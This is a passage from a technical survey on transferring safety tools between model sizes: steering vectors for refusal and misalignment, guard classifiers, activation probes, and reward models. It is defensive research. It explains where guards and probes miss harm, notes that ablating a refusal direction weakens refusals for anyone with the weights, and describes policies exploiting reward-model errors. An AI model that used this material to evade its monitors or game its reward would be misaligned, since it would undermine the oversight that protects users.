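Once the map exists, translating the vector takes one multiplication, and the constant plays no part. Let h₁ and h₀ be the small model's two averages, so that v = h₁ − h₀. Mapping each average and then subtracting gives

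(M h₁ + c) − (M h₀ + c) = M (h₁ − h₀) = M v

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) write in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a steering direction is a displacement, so the map's offset cancels when one maps it. An activation probe reads activations instead of changing them, so it needs a map fitted from the large model back to the small one.

Keeping the constant can badly distort the result. Suppose a small model has width 2, a large one has width 3, and the map turns (a, b) into (a, 2b, a + b) and then adds the constant (0, 10, 0). The direction (2, 0) should become (2, 0, 2), and its opposite should become (−2, 0, −2). With the constant added, they become (2, 10, 2) and (−2, 10, −2), which point in similar directions, so a vector meant to encourage refusal and one meant to discourage it would have similar effects.

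Bello and colleagues write their mapped vector with the constant, while Vitenko, Chen and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker leave it out. Leaving it out is safer, although the vectors in the first experiment worked with it, perhaps because the constant was small compared with the mapped vector.

Finally, the developer has to choose the steering strength on the large model, because typical activation sizes vary widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each steering vector to the length of the activation it changed, and still had to use strengths about ten times smaller for Gemma-3-12B than for a Llama and a Qwen model.

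### Gemma vectors that survived and vectors that didn't

Bello and colleagues tested their maps on multiple-choice questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would work in secret to achieve its goals. They steered Gemma-2 9B with either its own vector or one mapped from the 2B model, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. On most question sets, the two vectors produced preferences that were highly correlated and differed little.

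The correlation is weaker evidence than the small differences in the actual scores, because both measurements come from the same model answering the same questions. Some questions push the model towards "yes" whatever vector is attached, so even a weak vector could produce a high correlation. A direction that controls refusal also carried over between the two sizes, but that test used only 15 answers at each steering strength. If about half of the answers are refusals, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a considerable loss of effect.

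Chen and colleagues got much more uneven results with the same two models. They built vectors that make a model answer in a language other than English without an instruction in the prompt, and measured how often it did. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language for six of the 20 languages.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
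|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |

The German vector kept almost all of its effect after mapping to the 9B model, while the Czech vector lost its effect. The original Czech vector made the 2B model answer in Czech 42 percent of the time, so it did not cause the failure. French was unusual because the mapped vector worked in the 9B model, but the model's own French vector hardly did. An average over languages would not show the Czech failure or the French exception.

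Vectors for languages that were common in web text tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues had fitted the map on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, so it had little data on how the two models represent Czech or Greek. Vectors for following formatting instructions also gave weaker results. The researchers suspect this is because those vectors came from activations at the markers around each chat turn, which web text doesn't contain.

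Researchers can also fit a map using the models' token vectors. Every model stores one vector for each token, so two models with the same vocabulary already have matching pairs. Andrew Lee and colleagues used these pairs in 2025 to transfer steering vectors between Llama 3 models of different sizes. The fit counts common and rare tokens equally, which might help with the language problem. But token vectors belong to the input and output ends of a model, and researchers usually steer in the middle layers, so the method depends on those layers sharing much of the token vectors' geometry.

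### A direction carried to a model 138 times larger

VERS spans the widest gap in model size, although it changes the length of a model's reasoning, not its safety. Reasoning models often interrupt a solution with "Wait" and check their work, and many of these checks don't change the answer. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that discourages these checks and mapped it to three larger Qwen3 models.

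Vitenko derived the direction using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other turns the description back into an activation. He took 35 points in one solution at which the 1.7B model was about to express doubt, and edited the description at each point so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. He averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations to get the direction, then added it at paragraph breaks during generation.

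| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competitions | Accuracy change, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Accuracy changes are in percentage points. MATH is a set of school competition problems on which the three larger models already scored at least 97.8 percent without steering, so it is a weak test of whether steering made their reasoning better or worse. On the second set, from harder competitions, accuracy clearly fell at every size. It fell most for the source model, so the drop probably comes from the direction itself and not from mapping it to larger models. Vitenko suspects that the direction suppresses some checks that these problems need.

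Random directions sent through the same maps made answers 3.5 to 7.2 percent longer, so the savings were not a side effect of a large push in any direction. The similar savings across sizes are less impressive than they look because Vitenko's tuning built in some agreement. He retuned the strength for each model and, among the strengths that kept accuracy within a set limit, chose the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The Qwen3 family is also a favourable case for this test because its smaller models were distilled.

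Vitenko also built ordinary difference-of-means vectors from both models, which allow a cleaner measure of how much of the effect is lost in mapping. The 8B model's own vector saved 26.7 percent of tokens, and the one mapped from the 1.7B model saved 22.0 percent, about four fifths as much.

The autoencoder transferred much less well than the direction it had produced. Vitenko used affine maps to feed it activations from the larger models, and measured how much of the variation in those activations remained after the autoencoder converted them to words and back. The share was 0.63 for the 1.7B model itself, but 0.33 for the 8B model and 0.39 for the 30B model. The maps alone preserved 0.58 and 0.69, so most of the loss arose in the autoencoder. Its descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model. They correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with differences in how likely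 the two models were to start doubting. An auditor who used such a tool on a larger model would learn mainly about the text the model had read.

### Refusal from 1B to 72B

Early work on safety behaviours used small models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between models with at most 3 billion parameters. The vectors were for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The researchers mainly used a nonlinear map because affine maps gave mixed results.

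Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a far larger test, with 11 models from five families and sizes from 1B to 72B. They took a refusal direction from each model and carried it to the others with an affine map. To see whether it had any power, they added it while the target model answered harmless prompts and counted how many it now refused. They then compared this with the effect of the target's own direction:

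recovery = (refusals with carried direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with own direction − refusals with none)

The result depended mainly on the text behind the map.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |

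Random directions recovered at most 1 percent. With the better map, the size difference had no visible effect. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101 percent of the effect of the larger model's own direction when used on Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer reached 96 percent. The average was the same within model families as between them. For the opposite intervention, removing the direction from the target's activations, recovery rose less, from 71 to 82 percent. Removing the direction weakens a model's refusals, so the finding is also useful to an attacker who has the weights.

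### Why the text behind the map matters

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences with some algebra. Subtract the averages from both models' activations, and stack the small model's activations as the rows of a table X. Now suppose that the hypothesis is exactly right, so that some matrix B turns small activations into large ones. Ridge regression doesn't find B. It finds

M = B · S, where S = XᵀX (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

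and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The carried vector is therefore B S v instead of B v. The effect of S is to shrink each part of v according to how much the training text varied in that direction. If the total squared variation along a direction is s, that part keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of its length.

A refusal vector might have two equal parts, one for the topic of a request and one for whether the request is dangerous. Topic varies a lot among ordinary questions, so s might be 99 times λ in that direction, in which case 99 percent of the topic part survives the mapping. Only 10 percent of the danger part survives if s is a ninth of λ there, because danger hardly varies among ordinary questions. The mapped vector then steers mostly along topic and very little along danger. Adding a few harmful prompts raises s along the danger direction, so more of that part survives.

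Dividing the length of S v by the length of v gives a coverage score between 0 and 1, which is about 0.70 in this example. A developer can compute it from the small model alone, before steering anything. Across more than 16,000 runs with different models, maps and tools, Armstrong and colleagues found that recovery rose and fell with this score.

How well the fitting data covers a task depends on the form of the text as well as its subject. The researchers also transferred a direction used to score candidate answers for correctness. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, a set of science questions, but the map recovered only 16 percent of the gain on ARC. The direction is applied to a question followed by an answer, and the fitting data had only questions. When the researchers added questions with answers, recovery rose to 88 percent.

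The same explanation fits the lost Czech vector and may also account for the partial losses that Sadeghi and Becker found between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted their maps on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Mapped vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vectors, when both sets of vectors disturbed neutral text equally. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on texts involving those concepts. The three models are similar in size, so size can't explain the losses.

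### What the refusal result leaves open

The 102 percent figure is impressive as engineering, but the 54 percent figure is better evidence that models share a representation of harm, because the map behind it was fitted only on ordinary questions, with no harmful prompts. When the fitting data include harmful and harmless prompts, the map learns directly where the larger model puts each group. It could then send each group's average in the smaller model to the matching average in the larger one, even if the two models had little else in common. The random controls don't rule this out, because they went through the map fitted on ordinary questions.

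A further practical objection is that a developer with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and access to the large model's activations, can compute a refusal direction there without a map. Armstrong and colleagues accept this and treat the transfer of refusal as a scientific finding. They see more practical value in mapping tools that need labels. Their correctness direction required questions with known right answers, but only for the source model, and the mapped direction did better than anything they could build from the target's activations without labels. Mapping is also plausibly useful for VERS, since retraining the autoencoder for each larger model would be expensive.

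The test also measured whether a direction could make a model refuse harmless prompts. Such refusals show that the direction has an effect, but they are undesirable in a chatbot. A useful safety vector would raise refusals of harmful requests without affecting other responses. The addition test doesn't show that a carried vector can do this. At the tested strength, nearly every target model refused at least half of the harmless prompts even when its own direction was used.

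Other 2026 results are less encouraging. Armstrong and colleagues report that Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. A change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the mapping worked, and tests without random controls, including the Gemma refusal test, are hard to interpret. Poor coverage might explain Syed's result, or misalignment may be harder than refusal to capture in one direction.

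Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) studied steering between models with different architectures. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, quotes a win rate of 71.0 percent from it, measured at the best positive strength for each pair of models. Pinto points out that picking the best of several noisy measurements makes any method look better. At a fixed strength, the same method's average effect was −0.004, or practically nothing. Agarwal also found that transfer got worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such decline, with recoveries of 97 and 102 percent in their two smallest models.

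Even so, the source model probably has to be above some minimum size. Bello and colleagues ask whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, but nobody has tested a gap that wide. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it would work. In the Pythia family, 5 of 23 concepts could be steered in the 160M model, compared with 9 of 23 in the 6.9B model. If a small model represents a concept too poorly to be steered toward it, the small model can't supply a working direction for a larger one.

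Billa also proposes a low-compute test for screening concepts before fitting a map. It applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations and measures how often the right answer already ranks first. Scores from a 1.5B Qwen model predicted how well the same concepts could be steered in a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. The concepts were simple facts with one-token answers, such as which continent a place belongs to, so it is unclear whether the test would work for refusal or honesty.

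*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes safety directions from language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, that reduced unsafe output from an image generator and a video generator. Stronger steering blocked more attacks but made the output somewhat less useful.

### Strength has to be set where the model will run

Tuning the strength once for each model may not be enough. Pinto measured the strength at which a refusal vector reached half its full effect, testing the same models in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools over several steps. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed only 62 percent of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21 percent more than in chat. Pinto incorrectly predicted the direction of Gemma's shift based on results from the earlier models.

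Each vector in these tests came from the model it steered, so mapping did not cause the problem, but reuse makes it easier to overlook. Someone who moves a vector from a small chat model to a large agent changes both the model and the setting. A strength that was mild in the chat model could make the agent refuse ordinary work, or could have too little effect to matter. Finding the right strength requires test prompts for the behaviour in the setting where the large model will run, and collecting them is part of the work that reuse was meant to save.

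## Guard classifiers: judging the text of a model of any size

A guard classifier reads only text, so unlike a steering vector, it doesn't need a map to each new host or a strength tuned for it. The host's size can affect a guard only through what the host writes, but that leaves open how much the writing changes as hosts grow. Benchmarks show that small guards judge fixed collections of text almost as well as large guards. They provide much less evidence about how well one guard judges the text of a series of larger hosts.

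### How the host's size can still matter

Suppose harmful answers come in several kinds, such as blunt instructions, technical explanations and long chains of reasoning. A host of size N writes a share p_N(k) of its harmful answers in kind k, and the guard misses a fraction m(k) of that kind. The guard's miss rate for that host is

miss rate(N) = Σ_k p_N(k) · m(k)

The fractions m(k) depend on the guard, and the shares p_N(k) depend on the host. The miss rate is guaranteed to stay the same across host sizes only if the guard misses every kind equally often or all the hosts write the same mixture of kinds.

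In a hypothetical example, a guard misses 5 percent of harmful answers written in blunt language and 40 percent of those written in technical language. If a small host model writes a tenth of its harmful answers in technical language, the guard misses 8.5 percent overall. If a larger host writes half of its harmful answers that way, the guard misses 22.5 percent, although its miss rate for each kind of answer is unchanged.

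This is less of a problem for guards than it might be, for two reasons. Unlike a policy trained on a reward model's scores, the host isn't trained on the guard's verdicts, so they don't push it towards the guard's errors. Developers can also train a guard on text from models much larger than the guard.

### From labelled text to a working guard

Qwen built Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning Qwen3 chat models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B parameters. Safety-tuned models rarely write harmful answers, so Qwen generated examples of such answers with models that had received only pretraining, including one of 72B. Even the smallest guard learned from the text of a model 120 times its size. Qwen also collected written-out reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. To discourage the guards from relying on single words, it paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a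 bomb and one about making a cake.

Larger Qwen models labelled the examples by vote. Qwen checked the votes against human labels using the F1 score, the standard measure for guards:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The votes scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guard benchmarks usually multiply the score by 100.

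To find controversial cases, Qwen split the data in half and trained a stricter and a more lenient guard on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked a text as controversial if the two guards disagreed.

The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard gives its verdict once the host has finished. An operator who wants earlier warnings can resubmit the growing answer at intervals, but the guard then rereads the beginning every time. With a check every 32 tokens, a 1,024-token answer requires 32 submissions, which add up to

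32 · (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 tokens

The token-by-token version reads each token only once. It has two small classifiers on top of the model's last layer, one to check the user's prompt and one to check each new token of the answer.

To train this version, Qwen had to find where the harm in each unsafe answer begins. It cut the answer off at each token, had several models continue it, and ran the whole-answer guard on the results. If the guard rated at least 85 percent of the continuations unsafe or controversial, a 235B model checked whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm. In use, the newly trained guard raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row. In about 86 percent of 813 test answers, the first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked.

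### Small guards on fixed collections of text

The table shows average F1 scores for the whole-answer guards.

| Text to classify | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning traces and answers | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
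| Answers in 17 languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

In English, a guard 13 times larger scores only about two points higher. The choice of whether to count "controversial" content as safe or unsafe can change the score much more. On a benchmark from OpenAI, the 8B guard scores 68.8 if such content counts as unsafe and 81.3 if it counts as safe. Qwen's averages use whichever setting scored better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose a setting without knowing the right answers, so these averages overstate the performance of all three sizes.

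Size matters more in other languages, with a ten-point gap on the multilingual prompts. The token-by-token version usually scores about two points lower than the whole-answer version, but its 0.6B model falls to 64.4 on those prompts.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another Alibaba guard family, with 0.6B and 8B models. On general benchmarks, they averaged 82.5 and 82.8 respectively for prompts, and 84.8 and 85.7 for answers. Apart from the 8B model, the 0.6B model beat every other guard in the comparison, including one of 20B. On multilingual prompts, however, PolyGuard-7B and the two larger Qwen3Guard models did better.

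Part of the small model's lead comes from how closely its training matches the tests. The developers took their definitions of harm from the SEval benchmark, whose data also formed a major part of the training set, and SEval is one of the tests in the average. Without SEval, the 0.6B model would average 84.0 on answers, below the 85.9 of Qwen3Guard-8B with controversial content counted as safe. The two YuFeng models would still be only about one point apart, so the finding that size matters little within the family still holds.

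Even smaller guards are competitive. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a 0.3B-parameter guard averaged 87.7 on prompts, within 1.7 points of the best model tested, and responded up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on language models.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guard averages 83.63 on answers with 5 to 10 times fewer parameters than the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard, which both average 83.57. The guard misses 6.4 percent of the harmful answers in one benchmark but 30.1 percent in another. By the formula above, a guard like this can have a very different miss rate with a new host, even if its benchmark average is excellent.

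These results concern the guard's size when it runs, not the computation used to train it. Larger models labelled the training data for both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, and the small YuFeng guard learned from the 8B version's predictions. A small guard can apparently learn most of a larger one's ability to judge familiar kinds of text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that two smaller guards outperformed larger ones from the same families, and that all the tested guards did worse on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones.

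### Agent logs and unfamiliar languages

When a language model acts as an agent, a guard has to judge a log of tool calls and their results instead of an answer. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested existing guards on ATBench, a collection of such logs, in *UNIGUARD*. Both the 0.6B and 4B versions of Qwen3Guard do well on ordinary prompts and answers, but they scored 9.8 and 8.3 on ATBench, so the larger guard was no better at handling the new format.

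Pham and colleagues then retrained the 0.6B guard on 1,000 safety cases, presenting each case in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. Their training method rewards the guard for representing the same case similarly in every form. They repeated the training with the 4B and 8B guards. In the other two tests in the table, the guard judges whether behaviour breaks a written policy supplied with each case.

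| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| UniGuard 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

Retraining the smallest guard added 57 points on ATBench, and increasing the size from 0.6B to 8B then added less than half a point. Pham and colleagues conclude that the structure of the training examples matters more than size. But the scores are modest, given that a guard that called everything unsafe would score 67 on any test where half the cases are unsafe. The three sizes may therefore score alike because they all lack something the task requires, not because 0.6B is enough.

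The original 0.6B guard's confidence on these logs also differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points. Retraining reduced the gap to 8 points. Accurate confidence matters when an operator wants the guard to decide clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a person. Pham and colleagues used development data to set a confidence threshold at which the retrained guard would decide at least 80 percent of cases. On ATBench it decided 73 percent, compared with 34 percent for a version trained without the confidence objective.

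Guard size seems to matter more when the language is unfamiliar. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared guards' verdicts on agent actions before and after translating the user's request. Every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard below 10B parameters, while every significant change in guards of 12B and above was an increase in false alarms. Several smaller guards also raised more false alarms, so the difference by size is only a tendency. It fits Qwen's results, in which the 0.6B guard fell furthest behind on multilingual prompts. A small guard's good English score is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work for a host model that serves users in many languages.

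### One guard beside several hosts

Benchmarks like these compare different guards on the same text. Testing reuse requires one guard to judge the answers that hosts of several sizes give to the same requests. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Qwen tested its guard alongside only one live host, Qwen3-4B.

That test nevertheless shows that the form of the host's writing can affect how well a guard works. Qwen attached the 4B token-by-token guard to a system that discards recent text after an alarm and lets the host try again, up to five times. A 235B model then judged the final responses. The share judged unsafe fell by almost three quarters, from 52.5 to 14.3 percent, when the host's written-out reasoning was turned off, but only by half, from 56.2 to 28.0 percent, when it was turned on.

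The host and the guard had the same weights in both settings, so the difference comes from how the host was writing. Missed harm may not explain all of it, because the outcome also depends on whether the host's next attempt is any better. But Qwen found separately that harm in reasoning traces is harder to locate promptly. The guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in only about two thirds of 569 samples that included reasoning. If larger hosts reason at greater length, a guard's results with a small host may overstate how well it would work with a larger one.

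The closest test with two host sizes involves models that answer questions about images. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one detector with the same threshold for the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. The detector compares parts of an image with descriptions of unsafe content and masks the parts that match. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe responses fell from 46.0 to 10.3 percent with the 7B host and from 40.8 to 11.4 percent with the 13B host. On another, it fell from 58.6 to 3.4 percent with the 7B host and from 61.6 to 14.3 percent with the 13B host, so the larger host still gave about four times as many unsafe responses.

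This is weak evidence about text guards. The method also adds a safety instruction and changes how strongly the host attends to it, so the detector is only one part that could behave differently at 13B. The detector examines the user's image, which is the same for both hosts, so the test can't show whether a guard works on text written by a larger host.

Developers sometimes assume that changing the host model makes little difference. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two of Anthropic's guard systems, one protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other Claude Opus 4. They argue that the difference in host hardly affects the comparison, because earlier work had found that overall robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but they didn't test the same guard on both hosts.

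The host also determines which requests need a guard at all. A harmful request does damage only if the host answers it and the guard lets it through:

share that gets through = P(host answers) · P(guard misses, given that the host answers)

A guard's miss rate on the harmful requests that the host model answers can be much higher than its average miss rate. In one part of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the host answered 340 of 647 harmful requests and refused the rest. Llama Guard 3, an 8B guard from Meta, flagged 26 percent of the requests that the host refused but only 4 percent of those it answered. Adding the guard would have reduced the answered requests from 340 to about 326.

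A guard's accuracy on all harmful requests can therefore overstate how much protection it adds. Its benefit may also change with the host's size, even for the same requests, because a larger host may refuse different ones. This result concerns a guard that reads only prompts. A guard that also reads the answers has more information, since the danger in an innocent-sounding request may be obvious from the reply.

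A developer can run the missing experiment with an existing model family. Hosts of several sizes would answer the same prompts, human reviewers would label the answers, and the developer would compare the guard's recall and false alarms across sizes. The main difficulty is that well-tuned hosts refuse most harmful requests, so the test needs either many prompts or hosts without safety tuning. Reviewers also need subject expertise, or they may miss the same harmful technical answers that the guard misses.

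### Activation probes cost less but belong to one host

A text guard has to process everything the host has already processed. An activation probe avoids this duplication by reading the host's activations. In its simplest form it computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for a token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe reads all L layers of a host of width d, it needs about 2Ld arithmetic operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, for which the total is about 377,000. A text guard with N parameters needs roughly 2N, or 8 billion for a 4B guard, which is about 21,000 times as many.

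A probe can be accurate even though it takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained one on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain such information. When all the systems were set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe did almost as well as a text guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than another text guard about a third of that size. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The smaller text guard also did worse than the larger one, so although size has little effect on general benchmarks, it may matter more on technical subjects.

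The probe and the text guards also made different mistakes. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the text guards' scores than the two text guards' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than using either alone. In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text guard, and the system then combines the two scores.

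In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the guard, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system used about 40 times less computation than an earlier one that ran a text guard on every exchange. Calling the guard for only 5.5 percent of traffic would cut computation by a factor of about 18, and a newer guard model and a more efficient pipeline probably account for most of the remaining reduction.

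In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) built a somewhat larger probe for Llama-3.1-8B. It has 12.6 million parameters in six layers and reads the host's final-layer activations at the last token of the input. The probe scored higher than WildGuard, a 7B text guard, on the Aegis 2.0 benchmark (83.5 against 81.9) and lower on BeaverTails (82.7 against 84.4), though it had the advantage of training on other examples from the same datasets. It ran in under a millisecond, while the host typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output.

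Khatri and colleagues didn't test their probe on other models. Like a steering vector, it depends on its host's width (4,096) and on what each position in the host's activations represents. Anthropic's probe also depends on the host's depth because it reads every layer. It did better with all layers than with only some, so reading fewer layers to make a probe more portable would probably reduce its accuracy.

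The table compares the arithmetic, using the approximation of two operations per parameter for each token.

| Monitor | Operations | Input | Work for a new host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B text guard | 16 billion per token | Text | None to run it, but new tests |
| 0.6B text guard | 1.2 billion per token | Text | None to run it, but new tests |
| 12.6M-parameter probe | 25 million per check | Final layer of one host | New probe and tests |
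| Linear probe | 0.4 million per token | All layers of one host | New probe and tests |

Fitting a new probe does not always take much data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) fitted a separate monitor for each of 15 models, typically from 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. But almost every harmful example in these small samples is also a refusal, so the monitor may learn to detect that the host is about to refuse, which adds little protection. Adding harmful requests that the host answers would help the monitor distinguish harmfulness from refusal, but safety-tuned models answer very few of the openly harmful requests in standard datasets.

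The share of computation a text guard adds depends on the sizes of the guard and its host. An 8B guard beside a 4B host triples the computation per token, while a 0.6B guard beside a 70B host adds less than 1 percent. The case for a portable text guard is therefore strongest for large hosts, provided that a small guard is accurate enough on their output. Using a probe instead of a text guard saves the largest share of total computation when the host is small or the guard is large. Outside customers of a closed model can't see its activations, so they still have to rely on text guards.

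A developer can use a text guard to train a probe for each new host. Cunningham and colleagues trained their Sonnet 4 probe on scores from a text classifier, using about a quarter of their full set of exchanges, and found that more examples didn't improve it. When the host changes, the text guard can judge the new host's text immediately and label exchanges for the next probe. Any harm that the guard consistently misses will be mislabelled in the probe's training data, so the new probe also needs some examples that people have labelled independently.

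## Reward models: whether the judge must grow with the model it trains

Training pushes a policy towards the errors of its reward model, whereas a guard classifier doesn't push its host model towards the guard's errors. The main argument against reusing small components is therefore that the reward model must grow with the policy. Experiments show fairly consistently that larger reward models train better policies, but they don't yet show that a larger policy needs a larger reward model. How developers train the reward model also matters a great deal.

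### From preferences to scores

The usual reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a score for every token. The human preferences it learns from come as pairs of answers to the same prompt. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

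If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences more probable. A newer kind, the generative reward model, reads two answers together and writes a verdict such as "A", sometimes after writing out its reasoning.

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Training on the scores usually means reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes several answers and the algorithm makes those with above-average scores more likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

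Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the policy already writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the resulting KL divergence from the original policy as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence from the initial policy is about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and only about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

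OpenAI used a 6B reward model to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, at sizes of up to 175B parameters, about 29 times as large as the reward model. InstructGPT's success shows that a reward model can be useful even when it is much smaller than the model it trains, but it doesn't show whether a larger reward model would have done better.

### Why training finds a judge's errors

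Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's real quality X plus an unrelated error Z. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both follow a bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that the real share of any gain in score is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. If their variance is a third as large, three quarters of the gain is real.

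Under these assumptions, real quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. In practice, it often peaks and then falls while the score keeps rising, a stage called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers that grow well past the point where extra length helps.

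The case for a growing judge is that a larger policy can write a wider range of answers, including more that the judge scores wrongly, and may need fewer training steps to produce them. But a larger policy also starts with better answers, so it has less to gain from training and may not have to move as far from the kind of text that the judge scores reliably. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

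### A 12M judge under two policies

Measuring real quality during training normally requires a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the standard of real quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the 6B model.

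Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. The gain R in real quality followed simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

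With a fixed 1.2B policy, larger reward models had smaller β. In a hypothetical best-of-n example where α stays at 1, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the peak in real quality from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and doubles its height from 1.25 to 2.5. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimization before real quality falls.

To test whether larger policies are better at finding a reward model's errors, Gao and colleagues used the same 12M-parameter reward model to optimize policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters, 100 and 500 times its size. The 6B policy started with better answers and improved less. But real quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and real quality was also similar. A 3B reward model gave similar results. If larger policies were much better at finding errors, the 6B policy's real quality should have peaked at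 a lower KL divergence, or its gap should have been wider.

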